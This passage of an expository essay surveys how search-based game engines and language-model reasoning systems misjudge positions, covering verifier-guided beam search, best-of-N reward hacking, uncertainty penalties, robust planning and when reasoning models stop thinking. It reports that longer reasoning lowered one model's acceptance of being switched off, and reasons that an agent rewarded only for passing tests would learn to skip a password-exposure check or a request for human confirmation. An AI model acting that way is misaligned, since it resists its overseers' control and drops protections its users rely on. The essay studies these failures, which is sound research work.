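Ladders are especially revealing because beginners learn them first. Each side has almost no choice of moves, but the chase can last dozens of moves and its outcome can depend on a stone at the far side of the board. Programs without a remedy still misjudge some ladders after thousands of simulations per move. The remedies work, but someone had to discover each weakness before it could be fixed.

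### How often engines are wrong

Case reports can't show how often such errors happen, because people record striking blunders and nobody counts the positions that the engine judged correctly. Sometimes the judgement that an engine made a mistake also comes from a newer engine. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), for example, describes a game against AlphaZero in which Stockfish 8 rated its own position as slightly better after its 23rd move, while later versions of Stockfish rate that move as a serious mistake.

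An error rate requires positions with known answers. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used Go endgames that an exact solver can work out completely. They measured how often a strong KataGo network found a correct move:

| Positions | Number | Network alone | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endgame problems from a textbook | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| The same problems, with the contested areas separated | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
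| Positions from perfect play of nine of those problems | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The textbook problems are deliberately hard: the winning margin is half a point, and only one or two moves are correct. The same program is wrong about a quarter of the time on one set and almost never on another, so no single error rate describes it. Small error rates also compound over a game. If a program chooses correctly 98.3 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 90 per cent chance of getting six moves in a row right. When KataGo played the solver from positions in the third set, using 500 visits per move, it kept the win 90.8 per cent of the time.

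A strong record against other players can hide many errors. Husna and Müller cite an earlier study of the board game awari, in which two top programs that people had thought were almost perfect chose a correct move only 82 and 87 per cent of the time.

More search did not reliably help KataGo either. As Husna and Müller raised the limit from 100 to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. In one problem with a single winning move, KataGo gave every move less than a 40 per cent chance of winning, and after 25,600 visits it spent nearly all its search on a losing one. In another, it chose a winning move after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one with more search. It had rated the losing moves highly throughout, so the extra visits did little to favour the winning one.

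## Search guided by learned scorers and learned world models

The AlphaZero-style search with Llama2-7B treated each line of the model's reasoning as a move. Searches like this need a trained network to score the steps, because the rules of mathematics don't determine a score for a partial solution. The network can be a process reward model (PRM), which estimates whether each step is correct, or an outcome value model, which estimates the probability that a partial solution will lead to the right answer.

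### How beam search loses a correct solution

The simplest such search is beam search. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) describe a version with two settings: the number of candidates, $K$, and the number of paths to keep, $b$.

1. The language model writes $K$ versions of the first step.
2. The scorer rates them, and the program keeps the best $b$ and deletes the rest.
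3. The model writes $K/b$ next steps for each path it kept, which makes $K$ candidates again.
4. The program repeats the last two steps until all $b$ solutions are complete.

If the search deletes a path because of an evaluation error, it can't recover that path. Every later candidate extends a surviving path, so if no survivor can reach the right answer, further computation is wasted. The risk grows with each step. If the search has an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping at least one usable path at each step, its chance of still having one after ten steps is only about 60 per cent. MCTS deletes nothing and can return to a low-rated step, but, as with search traps in chess, that may take more simulations than the budget allows.

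Yu, Li and Wang compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes complete solutions independently, on two small open models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right. On GSM8K, the set of school math problems, PRM-guided beam search had over 20 percentage points more coverage when each method produced one solution. By 16 solutions each, repeated sampling had overtaken beam search, and at 32 it was about five points ahead.

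The reversal was larger on MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. This is beam search's lead over repeated sampling with DeepSeekMath, in percentage points:

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
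| Level 5, with no level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The comparison favours beam search in one way, because beam search generated eight candidate steps for every one it kept and so used far more computation per finished solution. It also favours repeated sampling, because someone with 32 different answers still has to pick one, and coverage equals accuracy only when something like a proof checker can identify the right answer.

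Beam search's coverage continued to rise as it kept more paths, but more slowly. When it generated more candidates per step but still kept eight paths, coverage stalled or fell.

To find the cause, Yu, Li and Wang completed each partial solution several times and counted it as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77 to 89 per cent of failed searches guided by the value model, the language model had generated valid partial solutions, but the program had deleted them all.

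They then tried randomly selecting which paths to keep, with better odds for higher scores. At their highest setting, a path with a score of 1 is only about 10 per cent more likely to be picked than a path with a score of 0, so the selection is nearly random. This method still kept a valid path more often than strict ranking did, by 6 percentage points on MATH and 11 on the unfamiliar level 5 problems. One possible reason is that the top-ranked paths resemble each other and share the same mistake. They measured the gain at single selection steps and did not measure how much of it carries over to final answers.

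### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection avoids early pruning because the model writes $N$ complete answers before the program returns the one with the highest score. It can still fail as $N$ grows, even with a very accurate scorer. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the scorer ranks all answers correctly except for one in a thousand, which is wrong but rated above everything else. A larger $N$ makes the program more likely to draw one of these wrong answers and return it.

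| Candidates | Chance that the chosen answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 93% |
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

The scorer is equally good in every row, but a larger sample is more likely to contain the answer it misjudges. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the first well-known curves of this rise and fall.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound with the same shape. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy by at most about

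$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

where $C$ is larger when the model rarely writes the answers that the comparison policy would give, and $\varepsilon^2$ is the scorer's mean squared error on the model's ordinary answers. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates. The second term grows, and Huang and colleagues construct cases where the actual loss grows with it.

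How much this matters in practice depends on the scorer. They used the small model Phi-3-Mini to generate an extreme number of candidates, 8,192 per GSM8K problem. Compared with a single answer, accuracy fell by 5.6 per cent with a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, but rose by 4.1, 12.1 and 13.1 per cent with reward models of 2, 3 and 7 billion. Fewer candidates might have given higher accuracy.

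Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that as $N$ grows, the average true quality either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once, which would make the best $N$ easy to find. The theorem holds if true quality itself reverses at most once as the score rises, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose the lowest-scoring 50 per cent of answers are wrong, the next 40 per cent right, the next 9 per cent wrong and the top 1 per cent right. Best-of-N is then right 41 per cent of the time with one candidate, 63 per cent with three, 29 per cent with 25 and 99 per cent with 500. Without the condition, a developer who sees accuracy peak and fall cannot be sure that the first peak is the highest.

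### Distrusting unusual answers

Huang and colleagues propose a selection rule that accepts an answer with a probability that depends on how far its score exceeds a threshold. The rule sets a fixed limit on how many times likelier an answer can become than it was under the language model. If the limit is 10 times, the misjudged answer in the example can be chosen at most about 1 per cent of the time, however many candidates the model writes. The same limit applies to a correct answer that the model rarely finds. On GSM8K, the rule turned the 5.6 per cent loss with the smallest reward model into a gain of 0.9 per cent. With the three larger reward models, its results were within 1.6 percentage points of best-of-N's.

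Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of unfamiliar answers. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. Its prediction error should be low on similar answers and high on unusual ones, so they subtract a multiple of that error from the score. They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K problems, then also tested it on harder mathematics and on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks:

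| Task | Reward model, best $N$ | Reward model, $N=512$ | With penalty, $N=512$ | Penalty alone, $N=512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The collapse on BigBench-Hard is the most severe in these studies. The penalty helped on all three tasks, but on the two unfamiliar ones the program did best when it chose the most familiar answer without using the reward model. Some of this may come from formatting. In the example that Yu, Wu and Block analyse, the answer the reward model scored highest is wrong and in the wrong format, and they suggest that the format made it look unfamiliar. Such a penalty could therefore reject a correct answer for being unusual.

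### Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search

*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea at every step of a search. Its method estimates how reliable each PRM score is and uses part of the budget to check the doubtful ones.

The estimate comes from dropout, which randomly switches off a small share of a network's units. Developers normally use it only in training, but Song and colleagues leave it on and run the PRM several times on the same partial solution. The score should barely change between runs if the training data firmly determine it, and vary more if the solution is unlike anything in training. In one of their examples, the PRM scored an incorrect step 0.85 and a correct one 0.76, so ordinary beam search would have ranked the incorrect step higher. But the variance was 0.032 for the incorrect step and 0.001 for the correct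 one.

In the basic version, the search handles each set of candidates as follows.

1. It scores every candidate seven times and computes the mean and variance.
2. It marks a candidate as doubtful if the variance exceeds 0.003. (Their formula compares the standard deviation with this threshold, but only the variance fits their example.)
3. It adds a bonus of $0.3\sqrt{2\ln t/K}$ to each doubtful candidate's mean, where $t$ is the step number and $K$ the number of scores so far. The candidate qualifies for rescoring if the total is no more than 0.04 below the best mean among the reliable candidates.
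4. It divides a fixed number of extra scoring runs among the candidates that qualify, with more for those with higher totals.
5. It divides a fixed number of next steps among all the candidates, in proportion to $e^{\bar R/0.2}$, where $\bar R$ is the updated mean.

At the fifth step of a solution, the bonus is 0.20, so a doubtful candidate qualifies for rescoring if its mean is within 0.24 of the best reliable one. The incorrect step in the example easily qualifies. But if its mean stays at 0.85 after rescoring and the program has 16 next steps to divide between the two, the incorrect step gets ten and the correct one gets six. The program uses the variance only to choose which scores to check, and a score that is unchanged by the check counts in full. The correct step stays in the search here because the program divides the next steps instead of giving them all to the highest-scoring candidate.

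Generating one step took 571 milliseconds on their hardware and one scoring run took 32, so they counted 18 runs as one generated step. The seven initial runs counted as about 40 per cent of a generated step. The adaptive version adds a small controller network, which Song and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. Its inputs are the scores, their variances, the depth and the remaining budget. At each step it resets both budgets, the two thresholds and how sharply the program favours high scores. Its reward is 1 for a correct final answer, minus up to 0.05 for computation.

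The paper proves two bounds on the search's loss. Suppose each set of candidates includes an unfamiliar one with probability $\varepsilon$, the PRM makes the search choose wrongly in those cases with probability at least $\rho$, and each wrong choice lowers the chance of success by at least $\Delta$. Over $T$ steps, ordinary search loses at least $T\varepsilon\rho\Delta$, which grows in proportion to the length of the solution. If the program instead averages more scores at each successive step, the loss is at most of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{T\ln T}$, which grows more slowly.

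The second result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the scores are unbiased, meaning that their average over dropout runs equals the true value. In the proof, every candidate at a given step gets the same number of runs and therefore the same bonus, so the bonus cannot change the ranking. The remaining benefit comes from averaging, which removes random error but not an error that the PRM makes in every run.

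**What they measured.** They tested five language models with three PRMs each and budgets from 4 to 256 candidate paths. These are averages over all combinations:

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 64.1% | 10.6% |
| Beam search | 64.6% | 10.6% |
| DORA, the strongest earlier method | 68.8% | 13.6% |
| Uncertainty-aware, fixed settings | 70.6% | 15.9% |
| Uncertainty-aware, adaptive | 72.4% | 17.4% |

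Song and colleagues report 73.73 per cent for the adaptive version on MATH-500, but their individual results average 72.39. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so differences on it are less certain. The best evidence that the uncertainty estimate matters is that removing it lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 87.7 to 85.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B with a PRM from the same family, and from 64.5 to 57.7 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B with an unrelated PRM. The drop was larger for the mismatched pair, as one would expect if the method corrects for unfamiliar inputs.

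### Planning inside a learned world model

Some planners also have to learn what their actions do. A chess program has the exact rules, but a robot may have only a world model, which is a network or statistical model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The planner chains these predictions together and picks the sequence of actions with the best predicted result.

An error in the world model does the most damage when it makes an action look better than it is. Suppose a delivery planner's learned map is perfect except for one bridge that doesn't exist. A test on random routes would find nearly all of them correct, but the planner looks for the fastest way across the river, and every fast route uses the imaginary bridge. If the map instead left out a real bridge, the planner would only take some longer routes. The imaginary bridge is another case of the optimizer's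 curse, with the added problem that each prediction builds on earlier ones, so once a plan has crossed the bridge, the model goes on predicting from a place the van can't reach.

One remedy is an ensemble, which is several models trained on the same task. Suppose five models predict how full a glass will be after a robot pours. They predict 79, 80, 80, 80 and 81 per cent for a gentle tilt, and 60, 70, 80, 95 and 95 per cent for a steep one. Both sets average 80, but the standard deviations are 0.7 and 15. A planner that subtracts a multiple of this disagreement from each action's value will choose the gentle tilt.

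Faroni, Odesco and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Planning with Inaccurate Models for Robotized Liquid Handling*, used this approach to make a robot pour from a wine bottle, though with a single model that supplies its own variance. They fitted the model to between 5 and 40 example pours. Their MCTS multiplies each action's UCT total by $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the action's share of the uncertainty among the available actions. Two actions with totals of 0.9 and shares of 0.2 and 0.8 would have adjusted totals of 0.72 and 0.18. The search is also meant to discard more uncertain actions at random when it adds new positions to the tree, but the published formula has the sign reversed and would discard the reliable ones. They report a much higher success rate than for planners without the adjustment.

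Because the shares are relative, the penalty cannot make the robot stop. If every available action is equally uncertain, each gets the same reduction, and the planner chooses among them as it would without the penalty. An absolute limit on uncertainty would let the robot stop and request another example pour.

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) describes a robust form of MCTS that considers a set of possible models around its best guess and values each action under the least favourable one. Suppose a risky action yields 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, while a cautious one yields 0.85 or 0.75 with equal probability. Their expected values are 0.9 and 0.8, so ordinary MCTS prefers the risky action. If the true probabilities may differ from the model's by up to 0.2, the worst-case expected values are 0.7 and 0.78,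 so robust MCTS prefers the cautious one. Dam and colleagues prove that their search approaches the worst-case value as quickly as ordinary MCTS approaches the ordinary value.

They tested it on Frozen Lake, a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes and sometimes slips. The planner assumed that the agent slips 30 per cent of the time. The two robust rows differ in how they measure the distance between models:

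| Planner | Slips 10% | Slips 30% (as assumed) | Slips 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MCTS | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| Robust, chi-squared | 55% | 35% | 18% |
| Robust, Wasserstein | 58% | 32% | 20% |

The robust versions reached the goal far more often in every column, including the middle one, where the model was correct and protection against model error can't explain the gain. A planner with a correct model and enough search should do about as well as possible, so ordinary MCTS's 10 per cent success rate there points to a computation error that the robust versions' caution happened to reduce. The robust versions also lost a larger share of their successes than ordinary MCTS did when slipping rose from 30 to 50 per cent. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence of better planning than of resistance to a wrong model.

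A third robust version, which used another distance measure, reached only 12 per cent in the middle column, so the results depend heavily on the choice of set. Dam and colleagues also chose the set's size by hand, and the guarantee does not cover a world outside the set.

### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

All these remedies need a way to recognise where a scorer or model is unreliable. In the best-of-N example, suppose a detector removes 99 per cent of the wrong answers that the scorer overrates. With 1,000 candidates, accuracy rises from 37 to 99 per cent. With 100,000 candidates, it is back at 37 per cent, because the search now finds wrong answers that the scorer overrates and the detector misses. The detector is useful because it lets the search consider a hundred times as many candidates before accuracy falls to that level, but it doesn't remove the problem.

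When a prediction is wrong, its uncertainty estimate is likely to be wrong too, because both usually depend on the same data. Dropout runs all use one set of trained weights. Models in an ensemble can agree on an error if they learned it from the same examples. The variance in the pouring robot's model depends mainly on how close the example pours are to the new one, like the error bars in the integration example, so it could be low even for a pour that gushes, if that pour falls between two well-behaved examples. Song and colleagues illustrate correct and incorrect steps with high variance, but their method cannot flag an incorrect step with a high score and low variance. KataGo's error estimate probably also failed to flag its mistakes when it lost to the cyclic attack.

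Making the detector more accurate in training doesn't necessarily help. Yu, Wu and Block tried larger versions of their small network, which halved its prediction error, but final accuracy on GSM8K dropped from about 82 per cent to 80 per cent or below. They explain that the larger versions also reproduced the reward model's activity well on unusual answers, so the error no longer distinguished those answers from ordinary ones.

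A workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search*, tests the weakness most directly. It uses the same name for a different method, which trains a separate model to predict when the PRM is unreliable and generates more next steps at the uncertain points. The uncertainty model did well on held-out examples similar to its training data, but in search the method only matched ordinary beam search on instruction-tuned models. On reasoning models, which are trained to work through long solutions, it did consistently worse as the budget grew. The paper's explanation is that search reaches unfamiliar states where the uncertainty model fails along with the PRM.

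How the method uses its budget may also contribute to the problem. Song and colleagues use most of their extra effort to check doubtful scores, whereas this method generates more candidates where the PRM is least reliable, which gives the PRM more chances to overrate one. The two results are compatible because Song and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models. It is still unclear whether their rescoring would help a reasoning model.

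## How well language models judge when to stop reasoning

In the searches in the previous section, an outside program decides how many steps to generate and when to finish. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o3 or DeepSeek-R1, makes this decision itself. It writes its reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at any point it can pick a marker token that ends the reasoning and starts the answer.

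A model could act as if it had calculated the value of computation, even though nothing in this process does so. It would reason longer when that was likely to correct a wrong answer, and its confidence in the answer so far would be well calibrated. That confidence would also have to affect when it stops, because a model could have an accurate signal of its own correctness and not use it. Most of the models in the studies below date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

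### Effort on easy and hard questions

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, tested 33 models on 1,460 easy questions, such as the length in centimetres of a one-metre steel rod, and 610 hard ones, including logic puzzles and competition mathematics. Some models let the user switch reasoning off, which shows what the extra tokens achieve:

| Model | Thinking tokens per easy question | Easy, without and with reasoning | Hard, without and with reasoning |
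|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 706 | 97.4%, 99.3% | 32.1%, 58.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1,632 | 96.9%, 98.3% | 18.9%, 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,588 | 95.9%, 98.1% | 14.0%, 47.7% |

Reasoning clearly helps on the hard questions, and the models adjust their effort. Sonnet 4 used about 14,000 tokens on a hard question. On the easy ones, Qwen3-235B wrote about 117,000 thinking tokens for each additional correct answer. Whether that is too many depends on how serious a mistake would be. The benchmark deducts a thousandth of a correct answer per token, and by that measure nearly all of this reasoning is wasted. The same reasoning might be worthwhile for a question about a dose of medicine. The differences between models are harder to justify, because o3 used 235 tokens per easy question with similar accuracy and also did best on the hard questions, at 65 per cent.

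A model can also abandon a good line of reasoning too early. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises 2025 results in which wrong answers used 225 per cent more tokens than right ones and switched between lines of thought 418 per cent more often. *SmartSwitch* (2025) reports that hasty switches are more common on harder problems and in wrong answers. But a model that is stuck will probably switch more and fail more, so these counts don't show that the abandoned lines were good. A better test would make the model continue an abandoned line and see whether it reaches the right answer. In a similar case, LCZero solved Plaskett's puzzle once it was given the first move.

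### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which more reasoning makes answers worse. The simplest task is to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange alongside irrelevant statements about probability. They varied the length of the reasoning either by asking for a larger budget or by sampling five answers to the same question and ranking them by length.

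Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 85 and 90 per cent in both tests. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent for its shortest answers to 30 per cent for its longest, but did not fall this way when the model was asked to use a larger budget. o3's accuracy was fairly stable.

Ranking answers by length cannot show whether longer reasoning causes errors, because a confused model may write more. Changing the reasoning budget is a better test, and its results were more mixed. On logic-grid puzzles, longer answers were less accurate for nearly every model, but Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and recovered as its budget grew. On ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

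Some of the errors seem to come from misjudging how hard a question is. One question resembles the birthday paradox, a probability puzzle, but asks only how many rooms there are. Models often recognised the paradox and attempted a complicated solution. o3 did better when extra distractions hid the resemblance. In another task, Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits. As it reasoned longer, it relied less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. The model needed data more than further reasoning, since examples with true grades largely fixed the problem.

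With longer reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 per cent, while o3's share rose from 72 to 76 per cent. Answers to most of the other safety questions showed little or no clear trend, and a multiple-choice answer is weak evidence of how a model would act. Still, a model's safety test results at one reasoning length may not hold at another.

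### Right answers that the model later abandons

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after every line and made it answer immediately. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen3's final answers were right 58.3 per cent of the time. Stopping it at its first right answer would have raised its score to 91.7 per cent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figures were 55.8 and 77.9 per cent.

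No real stopping rule could guarantee these gains, because stopping at the first right answer requires the answer key. The method also counts lucky guesses. On a question with four options, a model that made a fresh guess at each of five points would be right at least once 76 per cent of the time. But luck can't explain all of the gains. AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999, which are hard to guess, and in tests with images, models switched from right answers to wrong ones more often on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones.

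Caldarella and colleagues also tried stopping the model once its answer had stayed the same for several lines, a rule that doesn't need the answer key. Waiting for five lines cut the reasoning by about half but lowered average accuracy on the image tests from 66.5 to 64.3 per cent. Waiting for two lines lowered it to 63.2 per cent. Continuing after the answer has settled therefore sometimes helps, so the gap between the model's score and the score achieved using the answer key exaggerates how badly the model judges when to stop.

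### Signals inside the model

To stop at better times, a model needs some information about whether its current answer is correct. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) tested one on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open model, as it solved mathematics problems. The probe could predict whether the next intermediate answer would be correct before the model had written it, and it was most accurate just before the answer appeared.

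Part of this signal may only reflect how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared the activations with simpler clues, namely the solution's length, the probability of its tokens and the question's difficulty. Early in the reasoning, the activations added little to these clues in comparisons between different questions. But they still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, where difficulty is equal. This suggests that the activations carry some information about how the reasoning is going.

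*The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes rules that stop the reasoning when a probe's output or the model's confidence in a trial answer passes a threshold, or when the model's probabilities concentrate on few enough answers. These rules don't transfer easily between tasks. According to *SpecExit* (2025), asking for a trial answer with the phrase "Final Answer is" works in mathematics but fails in coding, where the model keeps writing.

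Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, argue that models have a stopping signal that ordinary sampling hides. Their search explored several lines of reasoning at once and kept those whose tokens had the highest average log-probability. On 100 competition mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 solved 92 with this search, compared with 84 using ordinary sampling, and its responses were about a quarter shorter. When the search used only the latest token's probability, the responses were even shorter, but the model solved only 79 problems.

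When the end marker appeared in the first kind of search, it was usually the top-ranked next token, which Huang and colleagues interpret as confidence that the reasoning is complete. The selection process may partly explain this high ranking, because a search that keeps probable lines of reasoning tends to discard those that end with an improbable marker. The experiment shows that comparing several lines can pick out short, good ones. A model that writes only one line can't make that comparison, so it may lack the same information.

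### Confidence before and after reasoning

Studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning improves calibration, partly because they compare different things. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that stated confidence is more closely related to the chance of being right in reasoning models than in other models. Confidence can have this close relation to accuracy and still be too high. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026), every model was still overconfident after reasoning. Blocking word sequences that contributed to overconfidence improved calibration more than normal reasoning did, so some of the confidence seems to come from the wording.

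Other studies make the same model reason for longer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions the models got wrong at every level of effort. Between the lowest and highest levels, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Longer reasoning made the models more confident in wrong answers. But any rise in confidence counts as worse calibration on questions a model always gets wrong, and the same rise on right answers could improve calibration.

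Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets consistently made the models more overconfident. Reasoning models were right 48.7 per cent of the time, compared with 89.3 per cent for a system that could search for evidence. The uncertainty here comes mainly from missing information rather than unfinished computation, since a model that has never learned what the experts concluded can't work it out by reasoning. A model that correctly judged the value of further computation would stop reasoning and look it up.

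*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. An agent that acted on this confidence would check easy answers too much and hard answers too little. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar pattern in how long models reason. The similarity suggests that confidence may control reasoning length, but doesn't establish it.

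There is also evidence that models fail to act on their doubts. The forum post *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* describes a 2025 benchmark of unanswerable and unclear questions. Reasoning models were often worse than other models at declining to answer these questions, and in several cases they expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still answered confidently.

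Training can make a model's confidence respond better to its reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence both before and after it reasons. After this training, the change in confidence was substantially more positive for right answers than for wrong ones.

### Training a model to reason less

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, built a reward based on the value of computation. For a question $x$ with the known answer $y$, a piece of reasoning $z$ earns

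$$\log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer with or without the reasoning, $l(z)$ is the number of tokens, and $\gamma$ is 0.1. The model writes four pieces of reasoning for each question and is then trained to imitate those with above-average rewards.

The VOC depends on what the agent believes before it computes, whereas this reward is calculated afterwards, using the right answer. The reward also measures log-probability instead of the quality of the decision. Raising the right answer's probability from 0.1 to 1 per cent gets the same reward as raising it from 10 to 100 per cent, although the first increase would rarely change the model's answer. The second term is the same for all four pieces, so it cancels out when training compares them. The comparison rewards shorter reasoning that works equally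 well, but it tests whether the question needed any reasoning only if one of the pieces contains almost none.

The current version of the paper reports savings of 23 to 45 per cent of tokens, and an earlier version reported 20 to 37 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B used 146 tokens per question with this method and 215 with a standard method that rewards only correct answers, while its accuracy was 63.5 per cent compared with 61.9. But the method barely changed how much the model adjusted its reasoning to the difficulty of the question. Its reasoning was 36.0 per cent shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 35.9 per cent under the standard method. For a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, this difference rose from 34 to 50 per cent.

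### Training agents to plan when it helps

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) studied agents that can write a new plan or follow the old one at each step. In Crafter, a survival game, an untrained Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four steps and 0.349 when it planned at every step. In a separate path-finding task, the agent that always planned doubled back most often, apparently because it kept changing its plan.

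They then trained the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B to choose when to plan. The intended reward at each step is the game's reward, minus a penalty proportional to the plan's length if the agent writes one. The trained agent scored 0.387, compared with 0.298 for one trained without plans, and used 85 per cent fewer tokens than the best 70B agent. This shows that plans help, but measuring how much of the gain comes from timing would require a comparison with a trained agent that plans on a fixed schedule.

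In early runs, penalties for long answers and frequent planning often made the agents stop planning altogether, so Paglieri and colleagues removed the penalties. The agents still learned from the game's reward alone to plan less often. In a separate test with penalties of 0.001 and 0.005 per token, the agents planned less and their scores barely changed.

Wang (2025), in *Dynamic Thinker*, gives a tree-search agent an explicit action that ends its search. The reward is the task's own reward minus a fixed cost for every step of search or action. In the tasks, the agent chooses from nine items to fill a knapsack with the most valuable load, sometimes with a bonus for a perfect solution. The scores below include the cost of searching:

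| Bonus | Cost per step | Learned stopping | Steps | Best fixed search | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0005 | 0.960 | 4.5 | 0.948 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 1.899 | 6.9 | 1.839 | 13 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 1.212 | 3.8 | 1.600 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.672 | 19.8 | 2.767 | 19 |

When the penalty for searching was moderate, the agent learned to search where it mattered. With a bonus of 2, it often searched as much as it could before its first choice, since one bad item can rule out a perfect solution. Without a bonus, it didn't search before its first choice and searched more later.

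When the penalty for searching was highest, the agent searched too little and scored far below one that always took nine steps. This may be because an untrained agent is penalized for each search step immediately but gains nothing until it has learned to use the results. That could also be why Paglieri and colleagues' agents stopped planning. If so, training can repeat the myopic rule's mistake of rejecting a first step because it has no value on its own.

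### Checks that the reward does not count

All three rewards balance the amount of thinking against a single measure of success: the probability of the right answer, the game's score or the value of the knapsack. Suppose a coding agent can spend 500 tokens checking whether its program exposes passwords, and the check finds a problem one time in 50. The check may be well worth the tokens to the user. But if training rewards the agent only for passing tests that don't cover exposed passwords, the check uses tokens without increasing the reward, so the agent should learn to skip it. The same would apply to asking a person for confirmation.

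This is an inference, since none of the three studies tested it. The closest evidence is that Paglieri and colleagues' penalised agents wrote fewer and shorter plans with little effect on their scores. People could also guide an agent by writing its plans, a use that the scores didn't measure. With human-written plans, an agent collected diamonds and completed the game, which no agent did alone. A direct test would leave one kind of harm out of the reward, train agents under several per-token penalties, and count how often they still check for that harm.

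## Whether a planner's misjudgement is an alignment failure

An agent that skips a useful check because the check earns no reward is competently pursuing the wrong goal, so most people would call it misaligned. A Go program that lets a weak opponent capture a ring of its stones is harder to classify, because its objective was to win and it lost.

### The case for incompetence

On a sceptical view, KataGo's error has nothing to do with alignment. The program has the goal its developers intended but fails to achieve it, much like a driver who misjudges a gap in the traffic. Better training or more search should therefore shrink the error, and both have to some extent. For example, training corrected AlphaGo's recorded delusions and enabled KataGo to beat the original attacker.

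The sceptic can also accept that some errors are very hard to remove without treating them as evidence of a wrong goal. New attackers kept finding rings that the retrained programs misjudged, but a chess player who never masters rook endings is still trying to win them. Incompetence also tends to be less dangerous than a wrong goal, because a misjudgement can frustrate the planner's own aims as easily as anyone else's, whereas a planner with the wrong goal uses all its skill to reach outcomes its designers would reject.

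### Goodhart's curse

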